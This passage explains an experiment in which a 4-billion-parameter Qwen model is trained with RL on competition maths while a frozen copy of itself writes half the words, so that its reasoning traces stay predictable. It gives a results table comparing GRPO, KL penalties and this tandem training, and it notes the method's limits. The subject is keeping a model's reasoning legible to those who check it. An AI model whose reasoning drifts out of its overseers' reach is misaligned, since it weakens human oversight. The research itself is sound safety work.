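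Jiao and colleagues applied this to RLVR with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and competition maths. The junior was a copy of the senior from before training. A coin flip decided which model wrote each new word. The reward depended only on the final answer, and training updated only the senior, using only the words it had written.

They then tested the senior alone and taking turns with the junior, switching after each reasoning step. The scores are the percentage of problems solved in at least one of four attempts. The last column is the junior's average cross-entropy on the senior's traces, where lower means the traces are more predictable to the junior.

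| Training | Senior alone | With the junior | Junior's cross-entropy per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 55.6% | 52.4% | 0.129 |
| GRPO, stopped at the tandem run's step | 53.1% | 50.6% | 0.114 |
| GRPO, KL weight 0.001 | 55.2% | 52.1% | 0.131 |
| GRPO, KL weight 0.1 | 50.2% | 49.2% | 0.114 |
| Tandem training | 54.9% | 54.7% | 0.118 |

Tandem training lowered the senior's score by 0.7 points when it worked alone, well within the margin of error of about two points. The senior's score barely fell when it had to share the work, and its traces were about 9% more predictable to the junior than with GRPO. The small KL penalty had hardly any effect on the score or on predictability. The large one made the traces more predictable but lowered the score by more than five points. The drop in score from making traces readable can therefore depend on the method as well as on how readable the traces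 have to be.

Tandem training also changed the senior's style. With ordinary GRPO, the senior used more headings, bold labels and dividing lines than the junior did, while with tandem training it used more phrases that connect one step to the next. Such phrases would help a person too, but Jiao and colleagues tested only whether the junior could predict and continue the traces. They note that a pair can also succeed because one model corrects the other's errors or solves part of the problem independently.

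The experiment was also a fairly easy case. Even after ordinary GRPO, the senior's and junior's next-token probabilities overlapped by 95.7%, so there was little drift to prevent. Tandem training raised the overlap to 97.2%. On a task that the starting model can hardly solve, having a junior write half the words would make successful solutions even rarer. The senior would then have fewer rewards to learn from, and the drawbacks of tandem training could be greater.
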